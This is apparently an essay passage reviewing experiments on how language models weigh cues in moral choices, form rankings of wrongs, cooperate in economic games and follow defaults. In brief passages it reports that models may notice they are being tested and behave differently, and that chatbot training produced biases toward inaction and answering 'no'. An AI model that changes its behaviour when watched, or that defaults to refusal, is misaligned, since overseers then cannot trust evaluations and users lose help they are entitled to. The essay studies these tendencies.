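Fatigue doesn't affect a language model's answers, so researchers can present the pairs that distinguish one decision rule from another as often as they like. Four experiments have tested how these models combine the facts of a case. In one, some models seemed to decide by a single cue. In two others, several cues influenced the choice, and in the fourth, many choices fit no stable ranking.

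### One cue that decides between patients

The kidney experiment described earlier uses all 28 possible pairs of eight patients who differ in age, drinking and health. In an earlier study, 289 people had judged all the pairs. Dickerson and colleagues gave the same pairs to nine language models, with 30 runs per model. They shuffled the pairs for each run and swapped the positions of the two patients in half of them. They ranked the eight patients by win rate, the share of their seven pairings that each patient won.

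Every model's ranking agreed with the human participants' ranking on the top two patients and the bottom two, and the differences were in the middle. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 put every young patient above every old one. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 put every rare drinker above every frequent drinker. The human participants mostly favored the young, but as a group they preferred a healthy old patient who rarely drank to a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models chose the young patient in this pair, which is the one from the table in the first section.

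Dickerson and colleagues say these models "invariably" choose by one cue, which is slightly too strong. Their win rates imply that the younger patient won about 96% of the contests between young and old in DeepSeek-R1 and 97% in DeepSeek-V3. In contests between patients who drank rarely and those who drank more often, the patient who drank less often won about 96% in Llama and 93% in Gemini.

These results count against tallying, which would have selected the old patient with two cues in his favor to receive the kidney. They don't distinguish take-the-best with age first from a weighted additive rule with weights of 4, 2 and 1. Both rules produce exactly the DeepSeek rankings, so increasing the number of runs beyond 30 wouldn't help tell them apart.

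Another of their experiments is more useful here, although they designed it to compare models with people. It gave exact ages, drinks per day and numbers of dependents for 14 pairs of patients, with 60 runs per model. In one pair, a 90-year-old who didn't drink competed for a kidney with a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day. A take-the-best rule that checks drinking first would give the kidney to the 90-year-old. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 chose the 32-year-old every time. Both models did respond to drinking, since they always chose the patient who didn't drink when both patients were 32.

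A rule of "drinking first" therefore doesn't fit the results of both experiments. A weighted rule that takes account of amounts can fit them if 58 years of age count for more than two drinks a day and 40 years count for less than five. Take-the-best would need a further assumption, such as that the order of the cues changed from one experiment to the other.

The number of dependents appeared to be a minor cue. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o usually gave the kidney to the one with more. But it chose an 18-year-old with no dependents over a 32-year-old with two. Take-the-best would produce this pattern if it checked age before dependents, but so would a weighted rule that gave dependents a small weight.

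The one-cue pattern also depended on whether the models could see their earlier answers. In the original setup, each question came with all the earlier questions and answers from the same run. Without this history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. Llama 3.3 stopped putting drinking first. When a young frequent drinker competed with an old rare drinker in the same state of health, it chose whichever patient was labeled "A". Perhaps a model that can see its earlier answers continues the pattern in them.

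Gemini 2.0 Flash gave strict priority to drinking only at the default "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. The DeepSeek rankings didn't change with temperature, which makes them the best evidence here for a one-cue pattern. But all nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Four graded cues

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, using cues that varied by degree. Each drug, for example, was rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one cue, so every choice involved a trade-off. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a version that reasons before answering and one that does little or no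 reasoning, for a total of eight settings.

For each setting and subject, they fitted a weighted additive model to the answers on 400 problems and used it to predict the answers on 100 new ones. The model has the form

log odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

where *d₁* is the number of levels by which A is better than B on the first cue, from −2 to 2, and *β₁* is the weight of that cue. The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B.

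The weighted model predicted 80.4% of the new choices. A rule that added the level differences with equal weights predicted 69.2%, and a counting rule equivalent to tallying predicted 63.4%. The language models therefore treated some cues as more important than others, and tallying describes their choices poorly.

Freedman and Toni conclude that simple heuristics can't match the weighted model, but the two simple rules in their appendix both use every cue. They did not test take-the-best or any other rule that decides on a single cue.

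The fitted weights give some idea of how such a test would turn out. To copy take-the-best, the top cue must win even when it favors A by one level and the other three favor B by two levels each. Its weight must therefore be more than twice the sum of the others, or more than two thirds of the total. Freedman and Toni report shares for two settings, and the top cue had 40% of the total weight in Qwen3-14B's policy choices and 38% in Ministral's software choices. For Qwen, one level of effectiveness (0.40) counts for less than one level each of compliance and safety combined (0.22 + 0.22).

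Random errors would mainly shrink all four weights together, so they are unlikely to explain why the weights are so even. The models probably combined cues or changed which cue they put first from case to case.

Freedman and Toni also tried a more flexible model, which estimates a separate probability for every combination of differences and so can represent almost any rule. It predicted 80.6% of the choices, only slightly more than the weighted model. It uses weighted predictions for combinations that were rare in the training problems, so this is not a strong test of rival rules. Much of the remaining 20% is probably due to language models answering inconsistently. When the researchers repeated a problem, sometimes changing the order of the cues or swapping the options, two answers from the same setting agreed 73% of the time on average.

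### What happens when a cue is removed

Fitted weights only describe past choices, so Freedman and Toni also removed cues, either by deleting a cue from the descriptions ("drop") or by setting it to medium for both options ("equalize"). Equalizing gives clearer results, because a model may infer the value of a deleted cue, as a person might.

Removing cues with larger weights changed more of GPT-5-mini's drug choices. In the two settings for which the researchers reported weight shares, removing the cue with the largest weight also changed the most choices. Equalizing effectiveness changed 46% of Qwen's policy choices, and equalizing reliability changed 38% of Ministral's software choices.

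If an agent follows take-the-best and the three levels are drawn evenly across problems, equalizing the first cue should change its choice in 52% of problems, the second in 16% and the third in 4%. Equalizing the last cue should never change its choice. That cue could decide only if the other three were tied, and the design excludes such problems because one option would be better on no cue.

The table compares these predictions with the measurements, both expressed as shares of the total effect of the four cues. The middle column assumes that one answer in eight changes by chance when a model gets the same question again.

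| Cue, by size of effect | Take-the-best without errors | Take-the-best with errors | Qwen3-14B, policy | Ministral-3-14B, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 72% | 50% | 45% | 37% |
| Second | 22% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 6% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| Smallest | 0% | 12% | 16% | 13% |

The cue removal results are currently weaker evidence against take-the-best than the evenness of the fitted weights. Both models responded to all four cues, which is consistent with weighing them, but some choices would change by chance whichever cue was removed. With a plausible amount of chance variation, take-the-best comes close to the figures for Qwen. Cue removal would be a better test if the experimenter also measured how often choices change when nothing is removed, and compared the result for each cue with that rate.

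Removing cues also showed that the fitted weights were a better guide to what a choice depended on than the model's own account. The models were asked to name the most important cue for each choice, and this was compared with the cue inferred from the fitted weights. The two differed in 314 cases across the three settings where the researchers removed cues. Deleting the cue inferred from the weights changed the choice in 186 of these cases (59%), while deleting the cue the model had named changed it in 113 (36%). When the researchers equalized the cue instead of deleting it, the figures were 187 (60%) and 96 (31%).

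However, removing one cue at a time can miss a cue that influences the decision. If efficacy and safety both favor drug A, removing either one may leave the choice unchanged because the other still supports A.

Each prompt in this experiment stated a goal, such as the best outcome for patients over five years, and the model only had to judge which option served it, so these choices weren't moral dilemmas either. Gigerenzer expects the same heuristics in moral and non-moral choices, but whether language models treat the two alike is an open question.

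### Adding up good and bad acts

Judging a person's character is a more clearly moral task. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's judgment of someone who has done two things follows from its judgments of each act alone. They tested ten models at or near the frontier in mid-2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

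The models first compared people described by one act each, from a list of 229, and said which person was morally better. The researchers turned the answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Two people with equal ratings should each win half of their comparisons, and in general a person rated *D* points higher should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The models then compared people described by two acts each, using 160 combinations, and the researchers rated these people the same way. If a model adds up acts, the rating of a person with two acts should depend only on the sum of the two single-act ratings.

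The sum explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people, but Zhang and colleagues point out that any rule in which every act counts would also fit well. They therefore looked for combinations of acts with the same sum, which simple addition would treat alike. One kind of person had done something extremely good and something slightly bad, such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car, and having drinks with a colleague during working hours. The other had done two slightly good things, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich and reminding a server about an unpaid bill.

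On average, the two groups had almost equal sums (2,119 and 2,120), but the people with one extreme virtue scored 35 points higher. All ten models showed this difference. The more extreme act therefore counts for more in combination than its own rating predicts. Similarly, people with two minor wrongs ranked above people with one extreme wrong and one minor virtue, although the sums were less closely matched.

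The formula above converts a 35-point lead into a win rate of about 55%. Someone who judged people only by their most extreme act would put the rescuer first almost every time. The models therefore don't fit this one-reason rule, and they don't fit simple addition either. They seem to use both acts and give extra weight to the more extreme one. They might also be averaging the acts instead of adding them, but the experiment can't distinguish averaging from adding because everyone in it has exactly two acts.

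The extra weight could be an artifact of the single-act ratings. Each act was in only about 15 comparisons, and an act that won all of them could be slightly or enormously better than its competitors. If the ratings understate how good or bad the most extreme acts are, a model that adds up the acts' true values will appear to give those acts a bonus. Zhang and colleagues checked this by leaving out acts that had won or lost every comparison, and the difference rose to 43 points. This makes the explanation less likely, though the ratings could also understate how extreme an act is if it lost once or twice.

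In a small study, 25 people agreed less about extreme acts than the ten models did. The models all favored the same person in each comparison. Participants made the same choice as the models 91% of the time when one person's acts were clearly better in total, but 62% of the time when the totals were nearly equal and one person had an extreme virtue. The 62% was not reliably different from an even split. The models may share a way of combining acts that many people don't use.

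### Reading the margin of a decision

All of these studies counted choices, so they recorded which option won but not by how much. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the decision margin directly.

Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Wasson and colleagues described two morally wrong acts to each model, numbered 1 and 2, and asked for the number of the worse one. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first thing the model would write. Suppose these are 0.72 and 0.24. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the odds are 3 to 1 that the model picks act 1 over act 2. In every model, the two numbers together had at least 98% of the probability on average, so ignoring other answers made little difference.

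One query to a model is enough to get this probability, whereas an experimenter studying people has to estimate it by asking the same question many times. But the method works only with models whose makers reveal the probabilities, so Anthropic's Claude could not be tested this way. The method also measures the answer before the model writes any reasoning, and a model that reasons first may answer differently.

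Margins could help with the kidney case, where choices can't separate take-the-best from weights of 4, 2 and 1. The two rules make different predictions about margins if one adds an assumption about errors. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses a common one, in which the probability of choosing patient A depends on the score *S* that the rule gives A relative to B:

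P(A) = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−βS)) + ε/2

Here *ε* is the chance of a guess, and *β* determines how strongly the score affects the choice. Suppose there are no guesses and *β* is 0.5. If patient A is younger, drinks less and is healthier, the weighted score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the probability of choosing A is 97%. If A is younger but worse on the other two cues, the score is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and the probability is 62%. Under take-the-best, only age enters the score, so the probability is the same in both cases.

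An experimenter could keep the patients' ages fixed, change only their drinking, and see whether the model's margin of preference changes. If it does, drinking has some influence even though age always decides who gets the kidney. A defender of take-the-best could reply that the rule predicts only which patient gets the kidney, not the margin. But that reply gives up the claim that the other cues have no effect once the ages differ, and ignoring those cues was the closest a language model could come to stopping its search.

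### Testing for a consistent ranking

Wasson and colleagues instead used the margins to test whether a model's moral choices could come from any ranking. A ranking must be *transitive*, meaning that if cruelty is worse than cheating, and cheating is worse than disloyalty, then cruelty must be worse than disloyalty.

The models compared short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty. One pair consisted of a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and an American ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers assembled six sets of seven acts, ranging from the most to the least severe, and presented the 21 pairs in each set in both orders. Testing five models on six sets in two orders gave 60 sets of choices.

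A probability of 0.6 could reflect a weak preference or a habit of choosing differently on different occasions. Wasson and colleagues therefore tested three models of what a transitive chooser would do:

- **The weak utility model** assumes one ranking. In every pair, the act that ranks as worse must have a probability of at least 0.5.
- **The high certainty model** is the same, except that the probability must be at least 0.9.
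- **The general random utility model** assumes that the chooser holds several rankings and draws one of them each time. The probabilities must then be a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven acts.

The last model restricts how the probabilities for different pairs relate to each other. Suppose cruelty counts as worse than cheating with probability 1, and cheating as worse than disloyalty with probability 1. Every ranking in the mixture must then put cruelty above disloyalty, so the probability for that pair must also be 1. A probability of 0.5 for cruelty over disloyalty would satisfy the weak utility model but violate this one.

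Of the 60 sets, 36 fit the weak utility model, 8 fit the high certainty model and 13 fit the general random utility model. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting the weak model and 6 fitting the strict one. Wasson and colleagues emphasize the failures, but 36 is far more than chance would produce, so the language models' choices clearly had some structure. If a language model chose at random in each of 21 pairs, its choices would form a ranking about once in 400 sets.

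Part of that structure, however, came from the order in which the acts were presented. When the researchers swapped the two acts in every pair, the ranking, or the list of transitivity failures, changed in 26 of 30 cases. Some rankings nearly reversed. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked physical cruelty as the worst of the seven wrongs before the swap and the least bad after it.

Position bias alone can produce transitive choices. A model that always answered "1" would produce a perfectly transitive ranking if the experimenter listed the acts in a consistent order, and the reverse ranking if the order within each pair were swapped. Experimenters therefore need to present every pair in both orders.

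### Why a threshold can break a ranking

Testing whether a model's choices are transitive doesn't show whether it weighs reasons or follows a heuristic, because both can produce transitive choices. A weighted additive rule gives each option a score, and scores can always be ranked. Strict take-the-best also ranks the options, provided that the cue values and the order of the cues stay fixed. It works like alphabetical order, in which later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same.

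The situation changes if small differences don't count. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky described people who compare options on the most important cue and move to the next one if the difference is too small. Suppose that someone deciding about a kidney treats ages less than 15 years apart as equal and then looks at drinking:

| Patient | Age | Drinks per day |
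|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 4 |
| Y | 40 | 2 |
| Z | 50 | 0 |

One simple rule gives a kidney to the younger of two patients, or to the one who drinks less if they are close in age. The rule picks Y over X and Z over Y, because each pair is close in age and the patient it picks drinks less. But it picks X over Z, because X is 20 years younger. No ranking of the three patients can represent these choices, even though they all follow the same rule.

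Tallying can also produce intransitive choices when cues have more than two levels and the rule counts how many cues favor each option. So if the cues mean the same thing in every pair, intransitive choices rule out the weighted additive rule and strict take-the-best, but other heuristics remain possible. The sets in Wasson and colleagues' experiment that did fit a ranking could have come from the weighted additive rule, strict take-the-best, or neither. The experiment's descriptions of wrongs aren't broken down into cues, so one can't tell which details a model used.

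### A ranking that appears only in the average

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before looking for a pattern. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models now fit both the weak utility model and the general random utility model. Gemini's result was the most striking, because none of its 12 individual sets had fit the general random utility model. All four models ranked physical cruelty as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study.

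It is easy to see how averaging can create a ranking. In this invented example, neither set of choices is transitive:

| Probability that the first counts as worse | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty or cheating | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Cheating or disloyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Cruelty or disloyalty | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.650 |

In Set 1, the model treats cruelty as worse than cheating, cheating as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than cruelty. In Set 2, it reverses all three judgments. When the two sets are averaged, all three probabilities are above 0.5 and the ranking, from worst to least bad, is cruelty, cheating, disloyalty. A reader who saw only the average would think the model followed this ranking, but it did so in neither set.

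Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings matched none of the rankings for individual severity levels. This is correct for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking in one of the six severity levels, in both presentation orders.

Averaging over both presentation orders is still a sensible way to cancel a preference for the first or second position. The result may describe a real tendency, but it is a mistake to treat that tendency as the rule behind each choice. This ranking is also hard to interpret because, in an earlier study, people rated the acts of physical cruelty as more serious than the acts of disloyalty at every severity level. The models may have responded to how bad the acts were, without ranking one kind of wrong above another.

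### Moral performance and moral competence

Wasson and colleagues take their question from *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026). Haas and colleagues distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. A model that gives the kidney to the right patient because that patient is labeled "A" performs well on that question but isn't competent. Competence is better evidence than past performance that a model will choose well in cases nobody has tested. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives organ allocation as an example of a decision where the difference matters.

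A claim of competence is therefore a claim about how someone chooses, like the claim that someone uses take-the-best. Both can be true at once, because a rule that uses one morally relevant cue and ignores the others still bases its choice on a morally relevant consideration, although people may think it leaves out too much. Wasson and colleagues also count the ability to weigh competing values as part of competence. On Gigerenzer's account, people often don't weigh values, so this standard might exclude much of ordinary human morality.

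Their actual test is milder. It requires only that choices fit a ranking, so someone who strictly follows take-the-best passes. But someone who counts age only when the difference exceeds a threshold fails, even though they respond to nothing but facts about the patients. The effect of presentation order is therefore stronger evidence against competence than the failures of transitivity, because which act comes first in a question is never a moral consideration. Wasson and colleagues note that presentation order also affects human moral judgments, and that nobody has established whether the effect is larger in language models.

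### Few cues or many

The kidney experiment suggests that some models use one cue, while the experiments on graded cues and on good and bad acts suggest that models combine several. The results may differ because the gaps between options differ in size. If one patient is 30 and the other is 70, age could decide the choice under almost any rule that uses it. When each cue has three levels and every problem involves a trade-off, the less important cues have more chances to affect the choice.

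A test with much smaller age gaps could separate take-the-best from weighing, as it could with people who compare exact ages. The 14-pair experiment includes a mild version of this test, a choice between an 18-year-old with no dependents and a 32-year-old with two. DeepSeek-V3 chose the 18-year-old every time, as an "age first" rule predicts. DeepSeek-R1 had also seemed to choose strictly by age, but it chose the 32-year-old in 35% of runs, so another cue sometimes outweighed age even when the gap was 14 years.

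There is also some evidence that models prioritize a single cue outside the simplest cases. Dickerson and colleagues gave models pairs of patients described by four or five cues each, with every question in a separate conversation. Many models did not trade off the number of serious crimes a patient had committed against having children to support or drinking less, although people did. The result depends on which cues are included, as one would expect if the weights are very uneven for some cues and fairly even for others.

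On balance, the experiments suggest that most of the models weigh cues rather than strictly follow take-the-best. The DeepSeek models are the most likely exceptions. The evidence isn't strong, because the four experiments used different models and tasks, and none tested take-the-best against a weighted additive rule on problems where the two disagree. Freedman and Toni have published their data, so anyone could at least add the missing rule to their comparison.

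The experiments also share a weakness in that their results depend on wording and order, as the swapped acts and the deleted conversation history show. Zhang and colleagues randomized the order of the options and acts so that a bias toward one position would not favor a particular act, but they used only one wording of the question, and a cue's weight may differ under another.

A more basic problem is that the experimenters had already decided what was relevant. The kidney prompts listed each patient's cues in a sentence, and the drug prompts listed four levels for each option. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, reviewed earlier tests of moral competence and criticized this reliance on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already identified. The experiments therefore tested only the decision rules in the fast-and-frugal account, not its search rules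 or stopping rules.

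## Games and simulated environments that vary the situation

One rule can produce opposite behavior in different settings, as tit-for-tat does. Testing the fast-and-frugal account therefore means changing parts of the setting, such as the other players, the default or the price of information, and checking whether behavior changes as the rule predicts.

With language models, researchers can fill a group with copies of one model, so that differences between groups can't come from differences between their members. They can also control how much each agent remembers, which can greatly affect its behavior. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one past round and 25% when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated, regardless of how many rounds it was shown.

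### Cooperation with and without reasoning

Economists study cooperation with the *public goods game*. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests language models on a version in which four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or contribute them to a group project. The project doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so each player always ends up with more by keeping the points. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points instead of the 100 they would have if nobody did.

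GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

Li and Shirado then compared four models with counterparts that reason before answering. They also used the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

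| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game together. Each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without that option, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and people in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

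Reasoning models can evidently follow a rigid rule too. At low and medium reasoning effort, another such model, o3-mini, mostly kept contributing about half its tokens whatever happened in the game. Its contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, although the last figure comes from a single run.

### The human hypothesis

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more. According to their *social heuristics hypothesis*, cooperation becomes intuitive because it usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and have reputations to protect. Someone who stops to think may notice that an anonymous one-off game lacks these incentives. The intuitive response would then be a heuristic that suits daily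 life but is also applied in the game.

Researchers still dispute the human evidence. Rand's own 2016 meta-analysis supported the hypothesis, but Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of the original experiments in 2017 and found that people under time pressure contributed about as much as people who had to wait. Among those who kept to the time limits, people under pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more. But most people in the pressured group had missed the deadline, and those who met it may have been more cooperative to begin with.

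An experimenter can switch a model's reasoning on or off without losing participants in this way, but it is still worth checking whether the model follows the setting. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) set Claude Sonnet 4.6 to low reasoning effort and found that it did no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers.

### Heuristic or training

The drop in cooperation resembles what the hypothesis about humans predicts, but it doesn't show that the quick, generous answer comes from a heuristic. A model that answers directly may still take every payoff into account. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in training as well as in whether they reason. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off avoids the difference in training, and in that comparison reasoning lowered cooperation by only 4 to 6 percentage points.

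The experiment with reasoning steps also used one model throughout, and the drop in cooperation was large. But GPT-4o was already contributing in 96% of trials, so almost any change in its answers would make it less cooperative. The request to reflect also included an instruction to consider the outcomes, which may have directed the model's attention to its own payoff.

A harmony game, in which cooperating is also best for the individual, is a useful control. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated in every harmony game. Models without reasoning sometimes didn't, so they can't all have been following a simple rule to always cooperate. The reasoning models can't be following a general rule against cooperating. Calculating the payoffs would explain their behavior, although each model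 played only once under each condition.

Reasoning doesn't always lead to correct calculation, however. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent loses nothing by helping. The reasoning model o3 still wrote about "leverage" and its "bargaining position", and often failed to cooperate. It seems to have treated a shared task as a negotiation, which is closer to applying a familiar pattern than to working out which action would bring the best result.

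Differences between companies' models suggest that training strongly affects cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of its decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%, and which company made a model was a predictor of how much it cooperated. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback rewards generous answers, while methods for improving reasoning descend partly from work on poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The claim about human feedback is plausible, but their experiments don't test either claim.

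A behavior learned in training can still be a heuristic, since people learn their heuristics too. To test whether an agent is using one, an experimenter can change the payoffs and see whether its decisions ignore them. In Li and Shirado's game, a player who contributes 100 points gets back 100 × 2 / 4 = 50. If the project multiplied contributions by five instead of two, the player would get back 125, and even a selfish player would do better by contributing. An agent that calculates its own payoff should therefore switch from keeping its points to contributing them when the multiplier passes four, while an agent with a fixed rule should behave the same above and below four.

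Some results hint at such fixed rules. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' contributions stayed the same even when the project returned nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the settings of their game for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini and found largely the same patterns of behavior. They present this as a sign that their findings are robust, but behavior that stays the same when the payoffs change may also mean that the models' choices don't depend on the payoffs.

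Other changes to the environment have had large effects. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model o1-preview did not cooperate at all in a repeated public goods game with punishment, but coordinated perfectly when they could exchange messages. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated more, and more steadily, when the instructions stressed a long future together. This fits Gigerenzer's claim that the setting can matter more than the agent's character, though agents that calculate would also respond to a long future.

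### Models that recognize the game

The public goods game appears in many textbooks, usually with the conclusion that a rational player contributes nothing. A reasoning model may be more likely to identify the game and give the textbook answer. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, agents whose cooperation declined over time cited the Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theoretic solution, far more often than agents whose cooperation grew. If the agents' explanations are accurate, some of the apparent greed may come from treating the game as a textbook problem.

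Li and Shirado began their instructions by telling the model that it was taking part in a study. They took the precaution of hiding how many rounds the repeated game would last, in case the models had read about the best strategy. In system cards, the reports published with new models, developers have also described models that notice when they are being tested. A model that knows it is in a test might behave more generously than it would in real use, or follow game theory more closely.

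Researchers can test whether an agent is responding to a textbook game it recognizes by putting the same payoffs into an ordinary task, such as several assistants sharing a computing budget, and comparing the results. Changing one detail at a time also offers partial protection, because recognition should affect the original and changed versions about equally. This protection fails if only one version looks like the textbook case.

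### Defaults and the word "no"

The organ donor example suggests that a simple way to test a model is to change what happens if it does nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with better consequences, they showed a stronger *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer doing nothing.

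Most of the models, unlike the people, also had a bias toward answering "no". 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model tends to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

This bias toward "no" can look like a default rule. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, describe a friend who can end the suffering of a badly injured deer. In one version the friend waits for an instruction, and in the other the friend will kill the deer unless someone objects. Their questions are the first two in the table below. A model that answers "no" to both has chosen inaction twice, with opposite results for the deer, so they count this as omission bias. But a model that simply prefers the word "no" gives the same answers. Adding two questions for which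 "yes" means doing nothing separates the explanations:

| If the agent does nothing | Question | Default rule | Bias toward "no" | Wants the deer's suffering to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deer suffers | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | No | No | Yes |
| The deer dies | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| The deer suffers | Will you keep your friend waiting? | Yes | No | No |
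| The deer dies | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes |

Across 218 pairs of this kind, Gemma-3-12B answered "no" twice in 55% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones in the same family. Without the two additional questions, these figures are upper limits on how often the models followed a default rule.

Lee and colleagues had picked the pairs on which models playing different moral philosophers disagreed. The average rate on these pairs was 30%, compared with 17% on a random selection. Models may fall back on inaction when moral reasons conflict, which would give the default heuristic the kind of trigger it still lacks. But a preference for "no" could also explain the difference, because it would have more influence on close decisions.

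Huang measured the influence of wording directly. The experiment asked ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas in many logically equivalent forms, for a total of 1.35 million answers. Suppose a model can favor a course of action by saying "yes" in one version and "no" in another. Let p₊ be the probability that it favors the action when "yes" expresses this, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

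stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull of the word = p₊ − p₋

If p₊ is 0.2 and p₋ is 0.9, the stance is 0.1 (almost neutral) and the pull is −0.7 (a strong preference for "no"). Huang also reversed the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91 on this scale, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters doesn't always prevent bias. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias in the yes-or-no test, but with letters it strongly favored whichever one affirmed the statement in the question. Huang therefore also let the models describe their decisions freely and had other models classify them. Two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers, so this is a practical way to avoid the problem. Because Huang's stories stay the same, the experiment measures wording biases but doesn't test for a default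 rule. A full test would combine Huang's variations in wording with Lee and colleagues' change of default.

Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had strong biases toward inaction and "no", but the version without chatbot training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. The models therefore probably did not absorb a human default heuristic from ordinary text, though training a chatbot to be cautious may teach it a similar one.

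### Defaults for agents that act

An agent choosing products on a website doesn't answer "yes" or "no", so a preference for either word can't explain its choices. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents shop in a simulated grocery store, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. For some agents, the store had already selected one product in each category. The researchers varied which one, so that an agent's taste in products could not explain the result. Without reasoning, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With extensive reasoning, they kept it 86% of the time.

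Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception to that average. Reasoning lowered its figure from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had any visible effect. Reasoning didn't weaken every influence, though. When the store labeled a product as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

Following a default can also be a good strategy. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had models choose between baskets of prizes whose contents were hidden. When the researchers offered one basket as the default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini always took it, while people took it 88% of the time. The default was the basket with the most prizes. GPT-4o earned about 180 points with the default on offer and 163 without it, while people earned 175 and 161. Accepting the default without looking further was ecologically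 rational here, but it would not have been if the researchers had offered a poor basket.

Neither experiment involved a moral choice. A shopper with no preference between two jars of sauce has little reason to change the default, but an agent might behave differently if the default harmed someone.

### Raising the cost of helping

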